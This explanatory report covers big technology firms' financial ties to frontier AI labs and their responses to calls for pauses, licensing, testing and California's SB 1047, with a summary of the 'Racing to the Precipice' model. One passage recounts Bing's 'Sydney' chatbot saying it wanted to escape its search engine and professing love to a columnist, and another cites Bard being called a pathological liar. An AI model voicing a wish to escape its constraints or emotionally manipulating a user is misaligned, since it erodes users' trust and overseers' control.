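# Big technology firms' investment in frontier AI and their positions on regulation and slowing down

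## The companies, their ties to AI labs, and what they have been asked to do

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier labs train these models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and five American firms provide most of the money, chips and data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Nvidia and Meta. They are platform companies, meaning very large technology firms that fund, supply or distribute frontier AI, and most of them do all three.

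The labs took these investments because they needed cash. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, after Amazon had passed up the role, according to *Tech’s biggest companies will see a giant payday from Anthropic’s IPO* (Weise, 2026). ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led the other companies to look for partners of their own. Google and then Amazon bought into Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic agreed to use Google's chips and made Amazon its main cloud provider, from which it rents computing. Few other firms could have invested that much. Even Nvidia could not at the time, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in 2026. The investors were therefore also suppliers from the start, and Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business in 2023, said the shareholding grew out of the business relationship.

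Over the same years, researchers, governments and eventually the heads of some labs asked the industry to be cautious. All five companies had a financial stake in how the industry responded. It is hard to tell whether that stake explains what they said, partly because one company often has several ties to the same lab, and those ties do not all create the same incentives.

### Five ties and how each one earns money

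A platform company may own part of a lab through shares or convertible notes (loans that the holder may turn into shares on agreed terms), and it earns when the lab's value rises. Microsoft held 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, all in non-voting shares, when it began trading in November, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). In late 2025, Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

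A company can record these gains long before it sells any shares. Alphabet recorded nearly $99 billion of gains on its stock investments in the second quarter of 2026, helped by its stake in SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with xAI earlier that year. Asianet Newsable's *Two Mag-7 Giants Hold Stakes In SPCX As Alphabet Discloses $94B Position* puts the stake at about 6%. Most of those shares were subject to short-term limits on sale. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the commentator Siegler (2026) interprets such stakes as hedges in case a company's own AI work falls behind. He also thinks the companies avoid taking control only because it would raise red flags. He is guessing at their motives, though owning shares in two competing labs is consistent with hedging.

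The second tie is the computing contract, under which a lab rents capacity in a cloud provider's data centres. Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the lab owes the agreed sum whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic has signed such terms with Amazon and Google. Such a contract softens the effect of a slowdown on the provider, at least as long as the lab can pay. A cloud provider can also be the one renting. Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month to use more than 110,000 Nvidia chips.

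Chip sales are simpler, since the supplier earns money on the processors that labs and cloud providers install. Nvidia dominates this market and reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google's are called TPUs. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named Google and Broadcom, another chip supplier, as partners in five gigawatts of new TPU capacity. Broadcom later bought Anthropic shares.

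Nvidia also helps its customers pay by guaranteeing other companies' obligations. These guarantees had reached $118 billion by November 2026, including $105 billion for a data-centre project in Ohio for OpenAI, according to Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?*. Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia's own money may be creating the demand for its products. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia was "double exposed" because its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings would both fall if AI spending faltered.

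The fourth tie is resale. A cloud provider offers a lab's models to its own business customers and keeps a fee on what they spend. Amazon does this through a marketplace called Bedrock. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* notes that Bedrock gives other companies access to models that compete with Amazon's own. Sales through the big clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft is also entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, subject to a cap. TechCrunch has reported the share as 20%, but neither company has publicly confirmed this.

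The fifth tie is rivalry through first-party models, which a platform company builds itself. These models earn subscriptions and usage fees, and they improve the products that contain them. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, Microsoft has its MAI models and Meta has Muse. This rivalry may conflict with the interests created by the other four ties. A company that owns shares in Anthropic or rents computing capacity to it benefits when Claude sells. But a company whose own model trails Claude might be quite content to see Anthropic slow down for a while, provided that it did not have to slow down too.

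The table gives the position in the second half of 2026.

| Company | Labs in which it holds shares | What it sells to labs, or for them | First-party models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Computing through its Azure cloud; resale of labs' models | Yes: MAI | Infobae; Fortune; Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | Anthropic (shares and convertible notes), OpenAI | Computing through Amazon Web Services; its own AI chips; resale through Bedrock | Yes: Nova | Lichtenberg; Insider Monkey; Weise |
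| Alphabet/Google | Anthropic; SpaceX, which merged with xAI; owns Google DeepMind outright | Computing through Google Cloud; TPU chips; resale of Claude | Yes: Gemini | Lichtenberg; Asianet Newsable |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, and the younger labs Thinking Machines and Reflection | AI chips; guarantees for data centres | Yes: Nemotron, a family of open models, though chips are the main business | Mint; Nvidia |
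| Meta | None in Siegler's count of OpenAI's main owners or Lichtenberg's list of buyers in Anthropic's share placement | No cloud business as of September 2026 | Yes: Muse | Siegler; Lichtenberg |

Unlike the other companies, Meta has its stake in AI mostly in its own models and in data centres that it fills with other companies' chips. In September 2026 it set up a business to sell its Muse models and agents to companies, according to Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that renting out spare computing "makes sense", but for now Meta more often rents computing from others. In December 2026 it was close to a deal worth tens of billions of dollars to rent Google's chips, Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026) reported, though nobody had signed and the terms could still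 change. The supplier would be Crux AI, which is backed by Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone.

A very large part of Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI's growth comes from revenue rather than its shareholding. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices combined. Microsoft did not say how much of it was cloud rent and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales. Its investment in OpenAI added a net gain of $207 million in the same quarter. The two figures are not directly comparable, because revenue isn't profit and an accounting gain isn't the market value of a stake.

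### Requests for caution, from a ban to voluntary testing

The requests differ greatly in how much work would have to stop. The most far-reaching is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all mental work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The ban would have no end date, which makes it very hard for investors to plan around, but it would leave today's products on the market.

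A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above some level of capability. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, was for a pause of at least six months. Existing models would stay on sale during a pause on training, so resale fees and much of the rent would keep coming in. Orders for the next round of chips and data centres would fall first, especially if customers began to suspect that a six-month pause would last two years.

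Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which model capabilities improve, without stopping. It sounds milder than a pause but is harder to define, because the parties need a way to measure capability and to tell whether rivals are keeping their word. One proposed check is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access to a lab who assesses whether it keeps its safety commitments. Without such a check, a lab that slows down risks that its competitors will not.

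Under licensing, a company would need a government's permission before it trained or released a model above a set threshold. Licensing ranks as less strict than pacing only because it need not delay companies that qualify. A regulator could make it stricter than pacing by refusing to grant licenses.

Mandatory outside testing would legally require a lab to give its models to assessors it does not control. The burden on the lab depends on what happens after a bad result. If a regulator can block the release, the requirement is close to a licence, but if the lab only has to publish the findings, it is a disclosure rule and the delay is roughly the time the tests take.

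When testing before release is voluntary, the company chooses the tests, judges the results and sets the release date. Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made such promises at the White House in July 2023. Voluntary testing is the least demanding request for a company to grant and the easiest to drop when a competitor is about to launch.

Ranking the requests this way obscures the fact that they raise separate questions about how fast development should go and whether a government should be able to compel anything. A pause or pacing could come from a law or from an agreement among companies. Licensing and mandatory testing are legal duties by definition, but they might barely affect the industry's speed. A company can therefore answer the two questions quite differently without contradicting itself.

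On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The heads of several other labs and of Microsoft also spoke in favour of a more measured approach. When Reuters asked Amazon for its view, a spokesperson replied late on 16 September, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety", The Straits Times reported. The spokesperson said that models should be released when they are ready and safe, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, and that the industry would work through the right protections "in partnership with government". Amazon did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would join the safety measures that the other companies had agreed to take together.

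Amazon supported testing and some role for government, but it did not endorse slowing down. Its position is rather vague; it named no law, so its statement could fit either voluntary testing or a legal requirement, and declining to endorse a slowdown is weaker than opposing one. No single tie to Anthropic clearly explains Amazon's answer. Amazon was Anthropic's cloud provider, reseller and competitor, and one of its largest shareholders, when Anthropic's chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

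Labs can agree on pacing among themselves without a statute, so an executive can also, without contradiction, welcome pacing in public while the company's lobbyists oppose a particular bill. The lobbyists may object to the bill's liability rules or prefer one federal law to fifty state laws.

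## 2019 to 2023: Microsoft's OpenAI deal, rushed chatbots and the pause letter

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and Microsoft at first saw it mostly as a cloud customer it might win from Amazon. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the early relationship appears lukewarm in them. Microsoft won the account in 2016. A year later, OpenAI made a much bigger request, for 10,000 servers to train an AI to play the computer game Dota 2. Microsoft declined because of the cost, and Google took the job. In early 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computing).

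By June 2019 Scott favoured investing, partly out of concern about Google. In an email, he told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing how well Google and Microsoft could train models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI.

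### What Microsoft got for its money

On 22 July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. They would build supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI would move its services there. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling new AI technology. According to the court documents, the deal also included an option to invest a second $1 billion, exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to the technology. In the announcement, Nadella promised to keep AI safety "front and center".

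OpenAI had just created a "capped-profit" company underneath the non-profit. Investors could earn up to a limit, and anything beyond it would go to the non-profit. Hood wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she added, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return. Microsoft gained from speed because cloud revenue would grow with every training run and new user, even after the capped return reached its limit.

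Microsoft's investment also gave it a veto. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, investors holding a majority of the contributed capital had to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change to the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85% of that capital. But it had no seat on the non-profit's board, which ran OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

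In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose this until January 2023. In between, it seems to have pressed OpenAI to start earning revenue. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the lab cited most often in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before Microsoft made its next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. This is Altman's account of what they said, and he had his own reasons for wanting staff to hit a target. But Murati wrote the notes at the time, and she later testified that Altman told her the same thing directly.

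On 23 January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced its next investment in OpenAI without giving the amount. Quartz (2026) puts it at $10 billion, which brought Microsoft's total to about $13 billion. Azure became the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own consumer and business software and sell access to them through Azure. Each company could sell the resulting technology independently.

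Neither company published the profit share. Semafor reported that month that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and would then hold 49% of the company. Fortune (2023) described the arrangement as OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft, for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI made money. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a capped-profit company under the non-profit's control. The two descriptions are compatible because Microsoft had a claim on most of the early profits, but the non-profit still appointed the management.

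Microsoft expected a lot from this. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) takes its headline figure from planning documents of early 2023, and GeekWire traces the same figure to a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to the board that January. That is about seven times the $13 billion invested. A footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. If the increase applied to the limit on Microsoft's return, it partly paid Microsoft for waiting, because a delay in reaching the cap would also have raised the cap. So the profit share probably gave Microsoft less reason to hurry than the cloud contract did. (A later deal removed the caps altogether.)

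Nadella testified in 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams were short of computing power. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022 he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft. That dependency may have given Microsoft a stronger reason than its shares in OpenAI did to keep OpenAI from slowing down, because Microsoft had little AI of its own to put in its products.

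The exclusivity clause prevented Amazon and Google, the other two big cloud providers, from hosting OpenAI's models. The obvious alternative was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Some of them had worked on safety and had fallen out with the lab over its direction. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had paid about $300 million for a stake of around 10%, and Anthropic named Google its preferred cloud provider. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion, starting with a $1.25 billion convertible note. In return, Anthropic agreed to train its models on Amazon's own chips and offer them to Amazon's cloud customers. Google committed up to another $2 billion the following month. Both investors gained a large customer for their data centres and a leading model to resell, as Microsoft already had with OpenAI.

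### Bing and Bard

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. In mid-January, Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when to launch a paid version, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". The $20-a-month subscription started on 1 February. Nadella was pressing OpenAI to sell an existing model, not to train a stronger one, though the revenue would help pay for the next one.

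Six days later Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. According to Bass (2023), Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being the first to offer conversational answers. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. TechCentral reported that Google had opened Bard to "trusted testers" and planned to release it to the public within weeks.

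In an interview with The Verge that week, quoted by Business Today (2023), Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, notes that Google's management had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

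Microsoft had less search revenue to lose than Google. It told investors on launch day that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue, and Bing had only a few points. Google depended on search advertising for most of its income, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might lead people to click on fewer links. Google therefore had a commercial reason to move slowly, until Microsoft made waiting seem worse than moving quickly.

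Both products showed faults within days. On 8 February Reuters found a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's promotional material for Bard, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape its search engine, and said it loved him, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Scott told Roose that such exchanges were part of the learning process and that nobody could have discovered these problems in a laboratory.

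Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft had already tested the Bing chatbot on users in India in November 2022, under the name "Sidney", and that people had complained about similar behaviour. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised the company for not disclosing the test at first, but credited it with a long record of leadership on AI safety and ethics.

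A more serious allegation about India came out in June 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times that some colleagues believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider launch. In the article, which the NZ Herald carried, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

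Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. This makes Kokotajlo's account much stronger, even though he was partly repeating what others had told him. It also raises doubts about Microsoft's description of the board. In a policy paper, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the review process in 2021, well before any law required it, and had used it for GPT-4. That could be true if the review took place before the February 2023 launch, but Indian users would already have had the model.

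OpenAI apparently wanted the wider launch to go more slowly too. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft, the investor, seems to have been in more of a hurry than OpenAI. Nadella conceded later in 2023 that he had overhyped the launch. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) quotes him attributing his challenge to Google to "exuberance".

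Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tested the chatbot before release had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of the company's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg that she had added to their list of risks and passed the list to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.

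### A model of the race

Ten years before these launches, three researchers at Oxford worked out how competition of this kind could reduce safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

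Only the winner's safety matters after that. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en),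 or zero if μ is at least en.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much each team minds losing. For example, if one team has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.6 and e is 0.5, the gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the probability of disaster is 40%. The rival could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of at most 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3, so it has nothing to gain from cutting. If e rises to 1 and the teams' capabilities stay the same, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the probability of disaster rises to 70%.

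In the remaining case each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
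| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and so does a higher μ, which means that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting. More teams increase the risk in these examples, although Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. They were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI by publishing careful measurements of who is ahead, which pacing agreements would probably require.

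The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, there is one race with one winner and no second chance. Precautions always slow a team down, whereas a real company may find that a safer product sells better. All teams dislike each other equally, and no government or customer punishes carelessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the careless winner suffers no more than anyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model to argue that if the winner gains a big enough advantage, the threat of a shared catastrophe would not persuade everyone to wait, however bad the catastrophe is. The prospect of finishing second removes the value of waiting.

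The model only partly fits Microsoft and Google in February 2023. Each brought its launch forward because of the other, and each released a product whose faults someone had already noticed. But neither won outright, and Alphabet's shares fell in a single afternoon because of a careless advertisement, a kind of penalty that the model leaves out. Shareholdings between the players would also change e. Once Google owned part of Anthropic, Anthropic's success was no longer a pure loss for Google, and according to the model, that should make both of them a little more careful.

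### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute also described AI development as a race in the open letter it published in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key players, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the letter. So did Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

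Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, responded within days on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast. He said the concerns deserved a hearing and he respected the spirit of the letter, though he did not agree with all of its details. The hosts asked whether he could email his engineers and tell them to pause. Pichai doubted that this would achieve much if other companies carried on, and said he saw no way to do it effectively without governments. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to that answer, since a team that raises its safety alone mostly increases its chance of losing. But the letter had proposed government action for this case, and Google did not go on to ask for a moratorium, which could have helped remove the obstacle Pichai described.

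People connected with Microsoft were less receptive to the letter. Gates, who had left the board in 2020 but still advised the company, told Reuters in April that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the problem. He said he did not understand who was supposed to stop or whether every country would agree to do so. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told Fortune that the request was ill-defined and that six months would not mean much. He wanted more investment in understanding, guiding and even regulating the technology. Altman said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea outright and held an online discussion with the researcher Andrew Ng on why a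 pause would be a mistake.

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, made the China argument most bluntly. He told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China", and that he preferred to bring everyone together to agree on safeguards. In the race model, his objection adds a team that the letter could not bind. How much that matters depends on how close the team is. A Chinese lab more than six months behind could not have overtaken anyone during the pause, but it could have narrowed the gap, and in the model a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous.

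The letter's organisers answered both objections. The letter itself cited human cloning and the modification of inheritable human genes as technologies that societies had held back despite competition. In April the institute published policy proposals that included outside audits of powerful models and controls on access to large amounts of computing, which would give a regulator something to check. Max Tegmark, its president, answered the China argument in Time magazine. He called the contest a "suicide race" that everybody loses if anybody finishes it, so there would be no benefit in beating China. Tegmark's reply persuades only people who already think that an uncontrolled AI would be about equally bad for everyone. Schmidt thought of AI as an ordinary source of national power, so he saw considerable value in finishing first.

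I find no sign that the financial stakes were needed to produce these objections.

Academics with no cloud business to protect, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, also criticised the letter. No lab announced a pause in response. Two months after the letter, Scott and Horvitz of Microsoft, Altman, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for a pause or slowdown.

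### Licences, brakes and promises

On 25 May 2023, Smith presented Microsoft's alternative to a pause, a blueprint for regulation, in Washington. Microsoft published an edition for India, *Governing AI* (2023), in August. OnMSFT's *Microsoft unveils blueprint for responsible AI governance in India* (2023) lists its five points. Microsoft wanted governments to build on official safety frameworks, require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and pass laws that treat each layer of the technology separately, from data centres to applications. It also called for transparency, with access for academic researchers, and for partnerships between governments and companies.

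Smith compared safety brakes to the emergency brakes in lifts and trains. A government would list the high-risk uses, such as running an electricity grid or a water system, and the law would require operators to keep a way of slowing the AI down or switching it off. Operators would have to test the brakes regularly. The brakes would apply to systems already in use, so they would not slow the development of new models.

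The licensing proposal in Microsoft's May blueprint went further. A developer of a highly capable model would need a licence from a new agency, and would have to notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks and test the model before release. Data centres running such models would also need licences. Altman had proposed licensing to the US Senate nine days earlier. Critics suspected Microsoft and OpenAI of wanting to keep out newcomers, who would find it harder to get a licence. Microsoft could benefit, because a developer without a licensed data centre would have to rent one, quite possibly from Microsoft. But a real licensing agency could also have refused permission for OpenAI's next model, and Microsoft was offering to accept that risk, at least on paper. In June, Google instead told the US Commerce Department that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own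 fields, with technical help from a central body, rather than leaving it to a new AI department.

Congress passed no licensing law. The White House instead obtained the voluntary promises of 21 July 2023, which Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI made alongside every platform company except Nvidia. The companies undertook to:

- test models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly with outside experts
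- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- let outsiders find and report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI for problems such as disease and climate change

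Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking them. None dealt with the speed of development.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later scored the 16 companies that had by then signed up, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose, which this method can't distinguish from neglect. In either case, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its word.

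### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not consult Microsoft. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The non-profit's legal structure was designed to allow this, because the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission and Microsoft had no vote despite its $13 billion investment.

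By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. He later confirmed an estimated cost of about $25 billion, enough to match the shares that employees stood to lose. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave with Altman, and the offer meant they would have jobs at Microsoft if they did.

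Microsoft could make the threat credible because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He did not present the takeover as his first choice. He testified that he feared that "all these people leave and they go to our competition".

Altman then consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith on who should sit on a new board. Nadella objected to two people, whom he identified in testimony in 2026 as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He said he opposed them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Bret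 Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed.

Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return, and said that the board could have ignored his views on candidates. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property, not control of the company. That describes the contract accurately, but the board had little authority left if keeping it meant losing OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. A pending share sale added to the pressure. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and staff stood to lose the proceeds if the sale collapsed.

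The episode is weaker evidence of how Microsoft would react to a lab that chose to slow down. The directors had accused Altman of not being candid and had not ordered a halt to any model, and Nadella's known objections to candidates concerned competitors, not safety. Still, the non-profit's power to remove a chief executive was the main safeguard OpenAI had offered against commercial pressure, and it failed within five days. OpenAI then gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on the new board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

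## 2024 to 2026: What the companies asked of lawmakers

By the end of 2023, most of the platform companies had said they supported some kind of regulation, which was easy to do without a drafted law to respond to. From 2024, legislators in California, Brussels, New York and Washington drafted legislation with thresholds, deadlines and fines, and the companies had to respond to those terms.

### SB 1047

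Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a level that no model on the market was known to have reached. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

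The bill's duties also applied to companies that provided the computing power for training, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of an early version. A cloud provider would have had to check the identity of any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. The bill therefore affected Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud providers as well as developers.

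The bill would not have required a licence, so it was milder in that respect than the licensing scheme Microsoft had proposed the year before. An early draft came closer to licensing because it required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training. In March 2024, the state's chamber of commerce led a coalition letter against that draft (CalChamber, 2024). The coalition argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue and that the bill would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting" field. But no federal law was close, and Fortune (2024) wrote in July that Congress had mostly given up on acting before that year's elections.

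Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers. Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said the bill would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times between April and August. Meta could not supervise what they did with it. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a developer could still face a lawsuit for carelessly releasing a dangerous model.

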